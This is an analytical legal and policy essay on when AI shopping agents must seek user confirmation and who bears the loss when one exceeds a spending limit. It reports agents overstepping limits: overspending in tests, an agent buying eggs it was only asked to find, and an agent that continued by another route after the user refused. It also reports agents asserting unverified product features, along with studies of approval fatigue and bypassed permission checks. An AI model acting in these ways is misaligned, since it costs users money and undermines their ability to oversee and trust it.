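Suppose Ana's agent finds a non-refundable ticket for €380. The price is within her spending cap, but if she changes her mind, she loses everything except any taxes the airline refunds. If "irreversible" includes anything she can undo only at substantial cost, it covers this ticket. Taken literally, the word also covers a cinema seat and a sandwich, and an agent that asked her to confirm those purchases would be of little use.

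A workable rule would require approval when undoing a purchase would cost more than a set amount. If that amount were €200, the €380 fare would need Ana's approval, but a €390 ticket with a €30 cancellation fee would not. If no amount is set, the agent should be free to buy the €380 ticket, because the €400 cap already limits her loss.

Waiving a legal right is harder to cover with a spending limit, because the user may receive money instead of paying it. Suppose Ana breaks her wrist on a wet hotel floor, and the agent that handles her messages accepts €50 "in full settlement". She has paid nothing, but she may have given up a claim worth thousands. An agent should always need confirmation to release an existing claim. This rule can't cover every clause that limits a user's rights, because most online shops have such clauses in their standard terms. For those clauses, the agent could ask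 for confirmation only when the terms are unusual, such as the unlimited indemnities discussed earlier.

A disclosure of personal data may involve no payment. If the agent sends a scan of Ana's passport to a travel site, EU data protection law may entitle her to have it erased, but erasure does not recover copies that others have made. The airline needs her passport number, so permission to buy flights covers sharing the number with the airline, but not sending the scan to a comparison site for a discount.

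Ending a contract can look like a saving but be hard to reverse. Suppose the agent cancels Ana's health insurance because it has found a cheaper policy, and the new insurer then refuses her because of an illness. The old insurer may not take her back on the same terms, and a right to withdraw from the new policy would not restore the old one. The agent should secure the replacement first and ask before it cancels.

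A general test could therefore be based on the user's position instead of the price. A commitment would count as reversible if she could return to substantially the same position by her own act, within a fixed time and for less than a fixed sum. A refund that depends on the seller's goodwill would not count. A reversible commitment can also become irreversible, as a US air ticket with free cancellation for 24 hours does on the second day. Providers will find this test manageable for purchases, where the terms state the cancellation fee. For the release of a claim or the end of an insurance policy, a statute should instead list the act as irreversible.

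### UETA section 10 and errors by the user's own agent

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) gives businesses a reason to offer confirmation, though it does not require it. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is a typical enacted version. Suppose Ana books on the airline's website herself and types 11 passengers instead of 1. She may avoid the order if the airline's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also promptly tell the airline that she did not mean to be bound, take reasonable steps to return the tickets and not have benefited from them.

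This right is mandatory, but a business can avoid the risk by showing a confirmation screen, an example UETA's comments give. The customer sees the details of her order and must accept them before the deal is complete. If the airline had shown Ana such a screen, she could not use this rule, even if she had clicked through without reading.

The rule does not cover the €900 ticket, because it applies only to an individual's own error and Ana's software chose the ticket. The airline's confirmation screen would also count against her, because it offered a chance to correct the order, even if her agent passed it in a fraction of a second.

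Vermont's wording is slightly more favorable to Ana. In Justia's *2019 Vermont Statutes* (2019), the rule covers an error made by the individual "or on the part of the individual". Ana could argue that the extra words must add something, and that they cover mistakes by software on her side. But people normally use the phrase for someone's own conduct. She would also still have to show that the airline's system offered no chance to correct the order.

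Another part of section 10 is more promising for businesses. If the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect changes or errors, and only one of them follows it, that party may avoid an erroneous record that the procedure would have caught. According to the comments, this rule covers machine errors as well as human ones. Ana's consultancy and the airline could agree that both systems will check every fare against a signed limit. If the airline's system skipped the check and sold the €900 ticket, the consultancy could argue for avoiding the order.

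The airline could reply that section 10 concerns changes and errors in a transmission, and that the order arrived as the agent sent it. But in one of the drafters' examples, the buyer's own system changes an order for 100 widgets to 1,000. The firm's case is similar if it asked for a fare of up to €400 and its system ordered one at €900. However, the agent also had to choose the flight, so there was no original order for it to change. The parties should remove this doubt by defining an order above the limit as an error.

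### The EU order button and right of withdrawal

EU law comes closer to requiring confirmation. Under Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader must show the consumer the main features and total price directly before she places a paid online order. She must then explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay. Any order button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise the order does not bind her, although the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that she may still choose to confirm it. The rule applies to airline tickets.

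According to Busch, it is unclear whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement or whether the consumer must confirm separately. Some agents click through websites as a person would, but others exchange data directly with the seller's system. Rules about buttons are impossible to follow in those exchanges because there is no button.

If an agent can acknowledge the obligation to pay, the airline complied with Article 8(2) when Ana's agent clicked a correctly labelled button. If only a human can, no consumer is bound by anything an agent buys alone, even a €2 song, and sellers would have good reason to turn agents away. A middle position is that Ana acknowledged in advance that she would have to pay, but only for purchases up to €400. This serves the rule's purpose, which is to stop people from incurring costs unknowingly, but it conflicts with the wording, which requires the consumer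 to give the acknowledgement when placing the order. An amendment would be safer than relying on a court to interpret the text that broadly.

The Directive also lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Since June 2026, Article 11a has required traders to provide a withdrawal function on their websites and apps. Busch raises the possibility of a "withdrawal API" that agents could use. The right works well for an agent's ordinary mistakes. If the agent buys the wrong speaker, Ana can send it back, usually at her own expense.

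The EU right of withdrawal does not cover passenger transport, or hotel rooms, car hire and events booked for specific dates. Sellers of these services cannot easily resell a seat or a room at the last moment, which explains both the exclusions and why so many of their contracts are non-refundable. Prior approval therefore matters most in sectors where EU law gives consumers no general right to cancel.

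European law requires online traders to give buyers information and let them review and confirm an order, but a trader's failure to provide one of these steps does not always release the buyer. The order-button rule expressly releases the buyer if the trader breaks it. The E-Commerce Directive requires traders to provide a way to correct input errors, but leaves the consequences of not doing so to national law. An article in Tech Policy Press therefore goes too far in stating that an agent's user is bound only if the agent had authority and the seller followed these steps.

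These rules may soon change. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. An accompanying proposed directive would amend the Consumer Rights Directive (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the main proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

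### The effect of a missing confirmation

Suppose a statute required Ana's approval for the €900 ticket and her agent bought it without asking. The legislature could choose among three effects on the contract.

| Effect | Ana does not want the ticket | Ana wants to keep the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | She owes the airline nothing | The airline may refuse to honour it |
| A contract she may avoid | She owes nothing if she objects in time | She keeps it for €900 |
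| A valid contract, with a claim against the provider | She owes the airline €900 and claims against the provider | She keeps it for €900 |

Each confirmation requirement has to be consistent with the principle that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. This principle appears in Article 5 of the UNCITRAL Model Law and in state enactments of section 14 of UETA, such as the Ohio text that Trellis reproduces. Hacker and Holweg want the EU to adopt it too, along with their list of acts that agents may not conclude.

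The third effect fits easily because the contract with the airline stands. The confirmation requirement is then a duty of the provider, as in Article 6 of the European Law Institute's rules, and the rules about loss determine who ultimately bears the loss. This protects the airline, which may not have known that Ana's approval was missing. It is inadequate for the hotel settlement, because Ana would lose her injury claim and have to prove its value in a dispute with a software company.

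A right to avoid the contract also fits. The contract is valid from the start, and a lack of human review is not enough for Ana to escape it. A specific confirmation rule must apply, the agent must have broken it, and she must object in time. To be fair to the airline, the right should exist only if the airline knew, or could easily have checked, that confirmation was required and missing. The order could include this information as data. The period for objecting should be short so that Ana can't watch the fare for a week before deciding.

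Treating the contract as non-existent creates the most tension with Article 5, which rules out a lack of human review as the "sole ground" for refusing enforcement. A statute that did this for every purchase by an AI agent would abolish that principle. If it covers only a few listed acts, it creates an exception, and a court would refuse enforcement because the statute requires approval for that type of act. A seller could still argue that a missing confirmation is just a lack of human review. A legislature that enacts both rules should therefore state that the confirmation rule prevails. It should also let the user approve the act afterwards, so that the other side cannot escape a deal the user wants.

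If the seller could see that the user had not approved a purchase, the user should have the right to avoid the contract. Otherwise, the contract should be valid and the user should have a claim against the provider. The release of an existing legal claim should have no effect until the user approves it. None of these remedies can recover a passport scan that the agent has already sent, so the software must block disclosures of personal data until the user answers.

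## Where to set the threshold, and whether people catch errors

A confirmation rule needs a threshold, because an agent that asks about every purchase saves its user little work. The right threshold depends on the price, how often the agent makes mistakes, how much money the user could get back, and whether she would notice a mistake when asked to confirm.

### A simple model of when to ask

The following model is an illustration, and its starting values are assumptions. A request for confirmation is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average:

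c < p × d × r × V

- **c** is the cost of the request to the user, mainly her time and attention.
- **p** is the chance that the purchase is an error.
- **d** is the chance that she catches the error when the agent asks.
- **r** is the share of the value that she could not recover afterwards.
- **V** is the value of the purchase.

Dividing both sides by p × d × r gives the threshold, V* = c / (p × d × r). The agent should ask about purchases above V* and make cheaper ones without asking.

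Suppose each confirmation request costs Ana €0.50, her agent gets 1% of purchases wrong, she catches 60% of those errors when asked, and an uncaught error loses her half the price. Each request then saves her 0.3% of the price on average, so asking is worthwhile only for purchases above about €167. The table varies one of these values at a time.

| Case | p | d | r | Threshold V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
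| Starting values | 1% | 60% | 50% | €167 |
| Ana catches few errors | 1% | 10% | 50% | €1,000 |
| Ana can recover nearly everything | 1% | 60% | 5% | €1,667 |
| Ana can recover nothing | 1% | 60% | 100% | €83 |
| The agent errs more often | 10% | 60% | 50% | €17 |

Reversibility matters as much as price because the formula multiplies the two. A €1,000 purchase that Ana can cancel for €50 puts as much money at risk as a non-refundable €50 purchase. If the rule uses the cost of undoing a purchase instead of its price, the starting values give a threshold of €83.

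The model does not account for the chance that a fare may rise while the agent waits for an answer, or that Ana may refuse a correct purchase. It also uses averages, so someone who could not afford to lose €900 would sensibly want a lower threshold. The formula does not suit acts whose harm has little to do with their price, such as sending out a passport scan or giving up a legal claim.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate model that counts the user's time instead of money and places several checks within one task. For shopping, they assumed that the agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of eight steps right, and so a 34% chance of getting the whole task right. Their 48 participants finished the shopping tasks 17% faster with checks along the way than with a single check at the end. Across all the tasks in the study, the extra checks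 saved time mainly when an error came early, because users could catch it before the agent built further steps on it. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task take slightly longer.

In that experiment the agent could always redo a wrong step, but an agent cannot undo a non-refundable purchase. The check just before payment therefore matters most, even if it saves no time. Zhou and colleagues recognise that booking the wrong flight wastes money as well as time, and they suggest studying checks that are mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

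### Why more requests can protect less

The formula treats d as fixed, but a lower threshold produces more requests, and people may read each one less carefully. Suppose Ana's agent makes five purchases of €300 and 45 purchases of €20 each month, with p at 1% and r at 50%. If it asks only about the five large purchases and she catches 60% of errors, the requests each month prevent an average loss of €4.50 and cost her €2.50. If it asks about all 50 and her detection rate drops to 20%, they prevent an average loss of only €2.40 and cost her €25.

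The best data on this effect come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That figure does not prove that users are careless. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time and a user catches 60% of its errors, she still approves more than 99% of requests. Finding out whether users are paying attention requires planting errors and checking whether they catch them.

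Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With the other starting values unchanged, the threshold would be about €590 at the 17% rate and about €2,000 at the 5% rate.

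Real shoppers may do better than that, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and a price is easier to judge than a command. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most requests with an automated check. But the fall over a session is what we would expect if requests wear people down, and there is no obvious reason shoppers would not tire in the same way.

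Many users turn approval requests off. In the same article, Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An earlier Anthropic study found that users do this more as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That share passes 40% by the time users have run about 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

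Anthropic describes this as accumulating trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an independent study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

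Users may also be unable to tell when they are checking badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw programming agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. A provider therefore cannot estimate d by asking users how carefully they check.

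### The experiment on user-written permission rules

The closest evidence on ordinary consumers comes from an August 2026 experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited US adults who did not work in the software industry and analysed results from 113 of them. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, such as sorting email, booking a ride to the airport and planning a trip. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond anything the user had asked for.

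Participants worked under one of three systems:

- **Approval of each action** (34 people). The assistant asked about all 18 actions.
- **Automated review** (44 people). An AI model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
- **User-written rules** (35 people). Before the day began, each participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of act: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

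People who wrote their own rules were the least protected, blocking about 40% of overreach actions, compared with 60% under approval of each action and 54% under automated review. After adjustment, the gap was 20 percentage points with approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points with automated review (3 to 26). Only the 20-point gap remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the required actions.

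The rules failed because they left most decisions to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 became approval requests, and participants approved 133 (67%) of them, compared with 40% and 46% under the other two systems.

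Two of the overreach actions were purchases:

| Purchase nobody had requested | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 approved (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 approved (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

Part of the difference may arise because participants who had chosen "never" did not see a request. This can explain only some of the difference for purchases, because 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for spending. Even if the other four had refused both purchases, the approval rate would have been 54%. Yan's design cannot show why people approved more often under their own rules. They may have felt less need to be careful with each request because they had already set a rule.

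Writing rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person. It did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules, although it might over a longer period. Participants reported a similar sense of control under all three systems, including the one with the weakest protection.

The experiment provides limited evidence about purchases. Nobody spent real money, and the two unrequested purchases were so small that the formula, with its starting values, would not have the agent ask about either. Participants who approved the insurance may have wanted it, so approval does not necessarily mean they missed an error. A call to the airport to confirm the flight was also overreach, and between 84% and 100% of those asked approved it. Participants could not include an amount in the spending rule, such as "allow up to €50, ask above that", so "ask" may have been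 the only sensible choice. The study lasted one simulated day. Yan also recruited extra participants for the user-written rules after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

Yan's data also give a rough value for c. Participants took about nine seconds to answer each request that an "ask" rule produced. At €20 an hour, that costs €0.05, which would lower the threshold from €167 to €17. Both figures are probably too low, because an interruption costs more than the seconds spent answering it. People may also answer quickly because they barely look at the request, in which case d is low too.

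### How often purchasing agents go wrong

Error rates depend heavily on what the tester counts as an error. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated world of shops and other businesses, with traps such as a fee that appears only at checkout. Three AI models with only basic instructions each spent more than the user had approved in 3 of 9 runs. Fo, the assistant made by the researchers' own company, Wajo AI, did not overspend in any run.

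Nine runs are too few to estimate a precise rate. A larger set of about 80 runs per system contained similar hazards inside ordinary errands, most of them involving spending. The three models did something the user had not agreed to in 8% to 25% of those runs, and Fo did so in 6%. These are error rates for runs that contain a hazard, and most real checkouts don't.

The same models completed only 33 to 38 of about 80 shopping errands, but an unfinished errand often costs the user nothing. Some failures also stay within every limit. In one task, the user wanted a $62 set of candles and allowed up to $70. The shop's cart page showed a code for 15% off, which two of the three models missed in every run. With those models, the user overpaid by $9.30, which no cap or confirmation threshold would have prevented.

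Cheaper models have trouble with longer shopping lists. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), eight agents built on models anyone can download succeeded on 30% to 67% of tasks with several items. The agent that found the largest share of the wanted items also tended to add unwanted ones. In *ShoppingComp*, Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported a score of 17.76% for GPT-5.2, but the product searches were deliberately difficult, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2.

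Testers choose hard cases, so none of these figures gives p for an everyday purchase. But they suggest that a p of 1% may be too low for unfamiliar shops and long lists. If p is 10%, the threshold falls to €17, and a user who caught only 13.6% of errors would still have reason to check purchases above about €74.

The kind of error also affects d. *Shopping Companion* (2026) sorted 69 failed GPT-5 runs into types. In one type, the agent claimed that a product had features it had not checked, such as being "pet-safe", usually because it had inferred them from the product's title. A confirmation request that repeats the false claim gives the user no chance to catch it.

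A confirmation rule also depends on the agent asking when it should. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent from 2025, made consequential mistakes in 13 of 100 tasks in an early test, including ordering the wrong food. OpenAI reported that its safeguards cut this rate by about 90%. The *Operator System Card* lists confirmation before critical actions among those safeguards.

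Operator nevertheless made the $31 egg purchase mentioned earlier without asking, although the user had told it only to find cheap eggs. NZ Herald reports that the eggs cost $13.19 and that a tip and fees made up the rest. OpenAI acknowledged the failure, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. When OpenAI tested a later version, it found that the agent asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, and in every financial transaction.

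The omissions behind the 6% failure rate may not be random. If they were, the rate would matter little. But an agent that mistakes "find eggs" for "buy eggs" has no reason to ask for confirmation, so a confirmation rule, like a spending cap, needs a check outside the agent.

### Whether confirmation mainly moves the blame

If people approve most of what they see, a confirmation request may do less to prevent errors than to make the user responsible for them. In *Delegating to Machines*, a slide presentation by lawyers for privacy professionals, Mathews, Radke and colleagues (2026) write that human confirmation gates "are not just good UX — they are legal evidence", and that they create a defensible record of reasonable reliance and apparent authority. On the same slide, they warn that users who face too many approval steps "approve everything without reading".

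The model can show how much loss a confirmation request shifts from the provider to the user. Suppose Ana's agent has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong nonrefundable €900 ticket. The provider must pay for errors the agent makes alone, but Ana must pay if she approved the purchase. Without a request, the provider loses an average of €9 per purchase. If Ana catches 13.6% of errors, a request prevents €1.22 of that loss and shifts the other €7.78 to her. If she catches 60%, it prevents €5.40 and shifts €3.60.

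A provider in that position would gain from every request, however pointless, and would have less reason to make its agent more accurate. It might ask about each €5 purchase just to have the approval on file. The extra requests would make Ana less likely to notice the one that matters.

The objection is weaker when the request is rare and clear. If Ana reads "€900, non-refundable, above your €400 limit" and approves it, she has made a decision, and it would be unfair to let her blame the provider or the airline for the price. Her approval is also much better evidence of what she wanted than a setting from months ago. The objection therefore supports limiting the effect of an approval, not abolishing confirmation. Between Ana and the provider, an approval should cover only the terms the request clearly showed. If the request left out the travel date and the agent chose the wrong one, her approval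 should not protect the provider. A court should also give less weight to the fortieth approval of the day than to the first.

### Fewer requests, clearer summaries and a delay

Providers can reduce the number of requests by sorting acts before the user sees them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks dangerous acts, approves low-risk ones and sends only the rest to a person, based on how reversible each act is and how much damage it could do. Under the formula, the likelihood that the act is wrong also matters. If a purchase breaks one of Ana's own limits, the chance that she does not want it might be 50% instead of 1%. The threshold is then about €3, so the agent should nearly always ask. The agent seldom needs to ask before repeating last week's grocery order.

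Automated review can do some of this sorting. Anthropic's system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company showed to testers, compared with 13.6% for the testers. Such review could stop obvious errors before they reach the user and leave her fewer requests to read, but it cannot replace her approval of a large purchase.

To keep requests few, the agent should also avoid repeating one that the user has refused. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If Ana has a 60% chance of refusing a bad ticket each time, and the agent offers three versions of it, the chance that she refuses all three is only about 22%. After a refusal, the agent should therefore not pursue similar purchases until she gives it a new instruction.

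Clearer summaries should raise d. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they had to read a long list of the agent's steps. A purchase request should instead start with any differences from the user's instructions, such as a higher price, a new seller or a feature the agent could not verify. Better wording will not be enough, though. Yan's participants approved many purchases they had not asked for, even though the requests described each action in plain language and gave the amount.

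A delay before the agent acts gives the user a chance to reverse a careless approval. Yan proposes, but did not test, a short countdown for reversible acts, during which the user can cancel. If Ana approves a non-refundable ticket, the agent could wait 30 minutes before paying and send her a reminder of the price. This would help only if she looked at the reminder, and the fare might rise in the meantime. A delay makes most sense when the purchase is expensive and not urgent, or when the seller will hold the price.

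## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its limits

Suppose the spending cap failed, nobody asked Ana to confirm, and she now has a €900 ticket she does not want and cannot return. Contract law determines whether she owes the airline the fare, and payment law determines whether her bank must refund her. Neither was written to decide whether Ana, the airline, the agent's provider or the bank should ultimately bear the loss when software ignores a limit.

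### The gap that software leaves in agency law

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai describe a principal who asks a human agent to spend up to $100 to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m. The postal service charges $75 and a courier charges $95. An agent who has reason to doubt the postal service may choose the courier, and the principal must accept the cost. But if the agent spends $150 without authority to exceed the limit, he must pay the extra $50 himself.

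The $50 claim belongs to the principal and assumes that he had to pay the courier. If the courier could not make him pay the agreed price, it would have its own claim against the agent. In common-law countries, the agent is liable even if he honestly believed he had authority. Under section 179 of the German Civil Code, an agent who knew he lacked authority must perform the contract or pay full damages, whichever the other side prefers, but an agent who did not know owes only what the other side lost by relying on him. The agent owes nothing if the other side knew, or should have known, that he had no authority.

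With a human assistant, whether the ticket binds Ana therefore determines whether she or the airline has to pursue the assistant for the money. Software has no money to recover, and Riedl and Desai point out that it does not face the financial and criminal penalties that discipline human agents. Ana therefore bears the overspending if the ticket binds her, and the airline bears the lost fare if it does not, unless the law makes a company liable in the assistant's place.

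### Dividing the €900

The table shows who would pay under six possible rules if Ana does not fly and the airline cannot resell the seat.

| Rule | Ana | Airline | Provider | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays all | €900 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| User pays up to the cap, seller bears the rest | €400 | €500 | €0 | €0 |
| User pays up to the cap, bank bears the rest | €400 | €0 | €0 | €500 |
| Seller bears it | €0 | €900 | €0 | €0 |
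| Provider pays the excess | €400 | €0 | €500 | €0 |
| Provider pays all | €0 | €0 | €900 | €0 |

If the airline resold the seat for €600, only €300 of the loss would be left to divide, so any rule that releases Ana should require her to give up the seat quickly.

Ana's willingness to spend €400 on a flight she wanted does not by itself justify rules that charge her €400 when the agent exceeds her limit. If the cheapest fare that day was €900, an obedient agent would have bought nothing, so the agent's disobedience cost her the full €900. In Riedl and Desai's example, the excess over the limit is the right measure because the document reached its destination and the principal would have paid up to $100 for that.

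A better rule would depend on what Ana does with the ticket. If she gives it up, the party responsible for the error should pay the whole €900. If she flies, that party should pay the difference between €900 and what an agent that stayed within its limits would have spent. With a €380 seat available on the same route, that would be €520.

### Leaving the loss with the user

Ana chose the provider, stored her card and decided how much to delegate. She can also limit the damage in advance by giving the agent its own bank account with a small balance, as Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends. It also seems fair that someone who enjoys the convenience of delegating should accept some of the risk, particularly since the airline did nothing wrong.

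Ana limited her risk with the tools the provider gave her, yet one such error could still cost her a month's savings. If users always paid, providers would have little financial reason to make limits work, apart from the customers they would lose over a bad reputation.

Making the user pay up to her own cap also penalises her for setting a high limit, even though the limit had nothing to do with the error. Someone who allows €5,000 for a laptop would bear €5,000 if the agent bought a €6,000 one she cannot return, while Ana would bear €400. If legislators want users to have a reason to choose agents carefully, a small fixed sum would spread the burden more evenly. Payment law already uses sums of around €50 for some unauthorised payments.

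### Leaving the loss with the seller

The airline controls its checkout, so it can decide whether to sell refundable tickets, ask for proof of authority or refuse agents altogether. It could also spread an occasional loss over millions of fares. But passengers who never use an AI agent would then pay slightly more to cover mistakes made by other people's agents.

A small hotel can spread very little of the loss when an agent exceeds its limits. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, finds that merchants already bear the loss in practice when a customer successfully disputes a credit card purchase. Large merchants can shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. A merchant with too many disputes can also be penalized by its payment processor or lose the ability to take cards. Goodwin warns that customers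 who merely dislike what their agent chose may claim a failure of delivery or acceptance.

The seller usually cannot see an agent's limit, so it should bear the loss only if the order stated the limit and the seller made the sale anyway.

### Putting the provider in the assistant's place

The provider wrote or configured the software that was supposed to stop at €400. It can correct a fault once for every customer, and it has data on how often limits fail. It can also include the cost of these losses in its price. To take invented figures, if one purchase in 5,000 broke a limit and the average loss was €500, covering every loss would cost €0.10 per purchase. A risk that is serious for Ana can therefore be routine for a company with many customers. The provider also sells the agent on the promise that users can set limits, so it is fair to expect the provider to cover the loss when a limit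 fails.

According to Goodwin, US payment law does not settle disputes between a user and a provider whose agent exceeded its authority. Courts would have to apply common-law principles case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Visa requires providers to enforce controls that match the authority the user delegated, but following Visa's rules does not protect a provider from a customer's claim.

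The European Law Institute's model rules for consumers also cover suppliers' liability to third parties. The rules separate the consumer's contract with the supplier of the assistant from her contract with a business such as the airline. Ana could claim against the supplier under the first contract if a limit did not work. Liability to third parties matters when Article 22 prevents the order from counting as hers, because the airline then has an empty seat and no customer. A claim against the supplier would serve the same purpose as a claim against an unauthorised human assistant does now.

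Sophia Tang warned at the European Law Institute's webinar that some of the liability rules might overburden suppliers and discourage innovation. Her concern should be taken seriously, but the size of the burden depends on what suppliers are liable for.

Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all of the user's specifications but leaves an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. A sensible traveller would have avoided the ticket. If providers had to pay for every such choice, they would be guaranteeing their customers' satisfaction, and Tang's criticism would be hard to answer. A recorded limit of €400 is different because software can easily check a price against it and the provider knows exactly what it has promised.

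The provider should therefore pay when its agent exceeds a limit, even without proof that the provider was at fault. If the agent makes a poor choice within its limits, the provider should pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. The provider's liability to sellers could follow the milder part of the German rule. It would then pay the airline what it lost by relying on the order, but would owe nothing if the airline had received notice of the limit.

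Some agents have no provider that can pay. A user may run free software on her own computer, or the company may be a start-up that fails after one bad update. Compulsory insurance could cover what the start-up owes, though it would add to new entrants' costs. A user who assembles her own agent from free components has taken over most of the provider's control, so she should normally bear the loss.

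### Leaving the loss with the bank

Banks can stop a payment before the money leaves, and they already absorb many fraud losses and spread them among customers. Kiplinger reports that American Express is currently the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. If other issuers sold such protection, competition would reveal its cost.

The argument against making the bank bear the loss is that it neither supplied the agent nor received Ana's instructions. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reports two industry leaders' view that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. Banks that had to pay for errors they could not detect would probably refuse to deal with agents. *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes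 major US banks already detecting and deleting third-party agents that act inside customers' accounts.

A bank that accepts a spending limit should bear the loss if it pays more than that limit. If Ana registers a €400 maximum with her card issuer and the issuer pays €900, the issuer has broken its promise to her.

### Overspending under US payment law

Suppose Ana lived in the United States and her agent bought a $900 ticket despite a $400 limit. Who bears the loss would depend partly on whether she had stored a debit or credit card.

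Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The authority requirement seems to favour Ana, whose agent had actual authority for only $400. But the bank could call the ticket in her name a benefit, even if she does not want it.

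Her larger problem is an exclusion for transfers by anyone she "furnished" with the access device, meaning the card, PIN or other means of making a transfer. The exclusion lasts until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. It covers overspending too. According to *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is fully liable if that person goes beyond what she allowed.

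Ana pays the $900 even if she argues that software is not a person and so falls outside the exclusion. The definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the software was her tool, she initiated the transfer herself. If the provider initiated it, the exclusion applies because the provider is a legal person and she gave it her card. Goodwin likewise sees little difference between handing credentials to a human and handing them to an AI agent.

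If the transfer counted as unauthorised, Ana would lose much less. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for no more than $50. If she reports it later, the maximum can rise to $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, she can also be liable for transfers made after those 60 days.

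A small amendment could extend this protection to overspending. At present, the consumer has to tell the bank that the other person's transfers are no longer authorised, and a message that the agent may spend up to $400 probably does not qualify. If the regulation recognised notice of a spending limit, the bank would bear the loss from payments above that limit once it had a reasonable time to act on the notice.

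Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit applies only if whoever used the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. State law determines whether that authority existed. Apparent authority is hard to apply to an online order if the seller never knew an agent was involved. In *Walker Bank & Trust v. Jones* (1983), the Utah Supreme Court found that two husbands had apparent authority to use their wives' card accounts, but those cards carried the husbands' names.

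Ana is unlikely to benefit much from this difference under the CFPB's comments. A cardholder who gives someone a card and permission to use it is liable when that person exceeds the permission, unless she has told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. Under another comment, a cardholder has no liability when a person without authority orders over the internet using just the card details. Ana's agent ordered that way, but she had given it authority to buy tickets, so the comment on exceeded permission fits her case more closely.

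If Ana paid by credit card and the airline fails to resolve a dispute, she may also raise against the card issuer most of the claims and defences she has against the airline, subject to conditions on the price and place of sale. Debit cards do not offer this right. The right does not create a defence, so she has nothing to raise if the ticket binds her under contract law. If the airline received her $400 limit and ignored it, she may have a good defence and could withhold any part of the price she has not yet paid.

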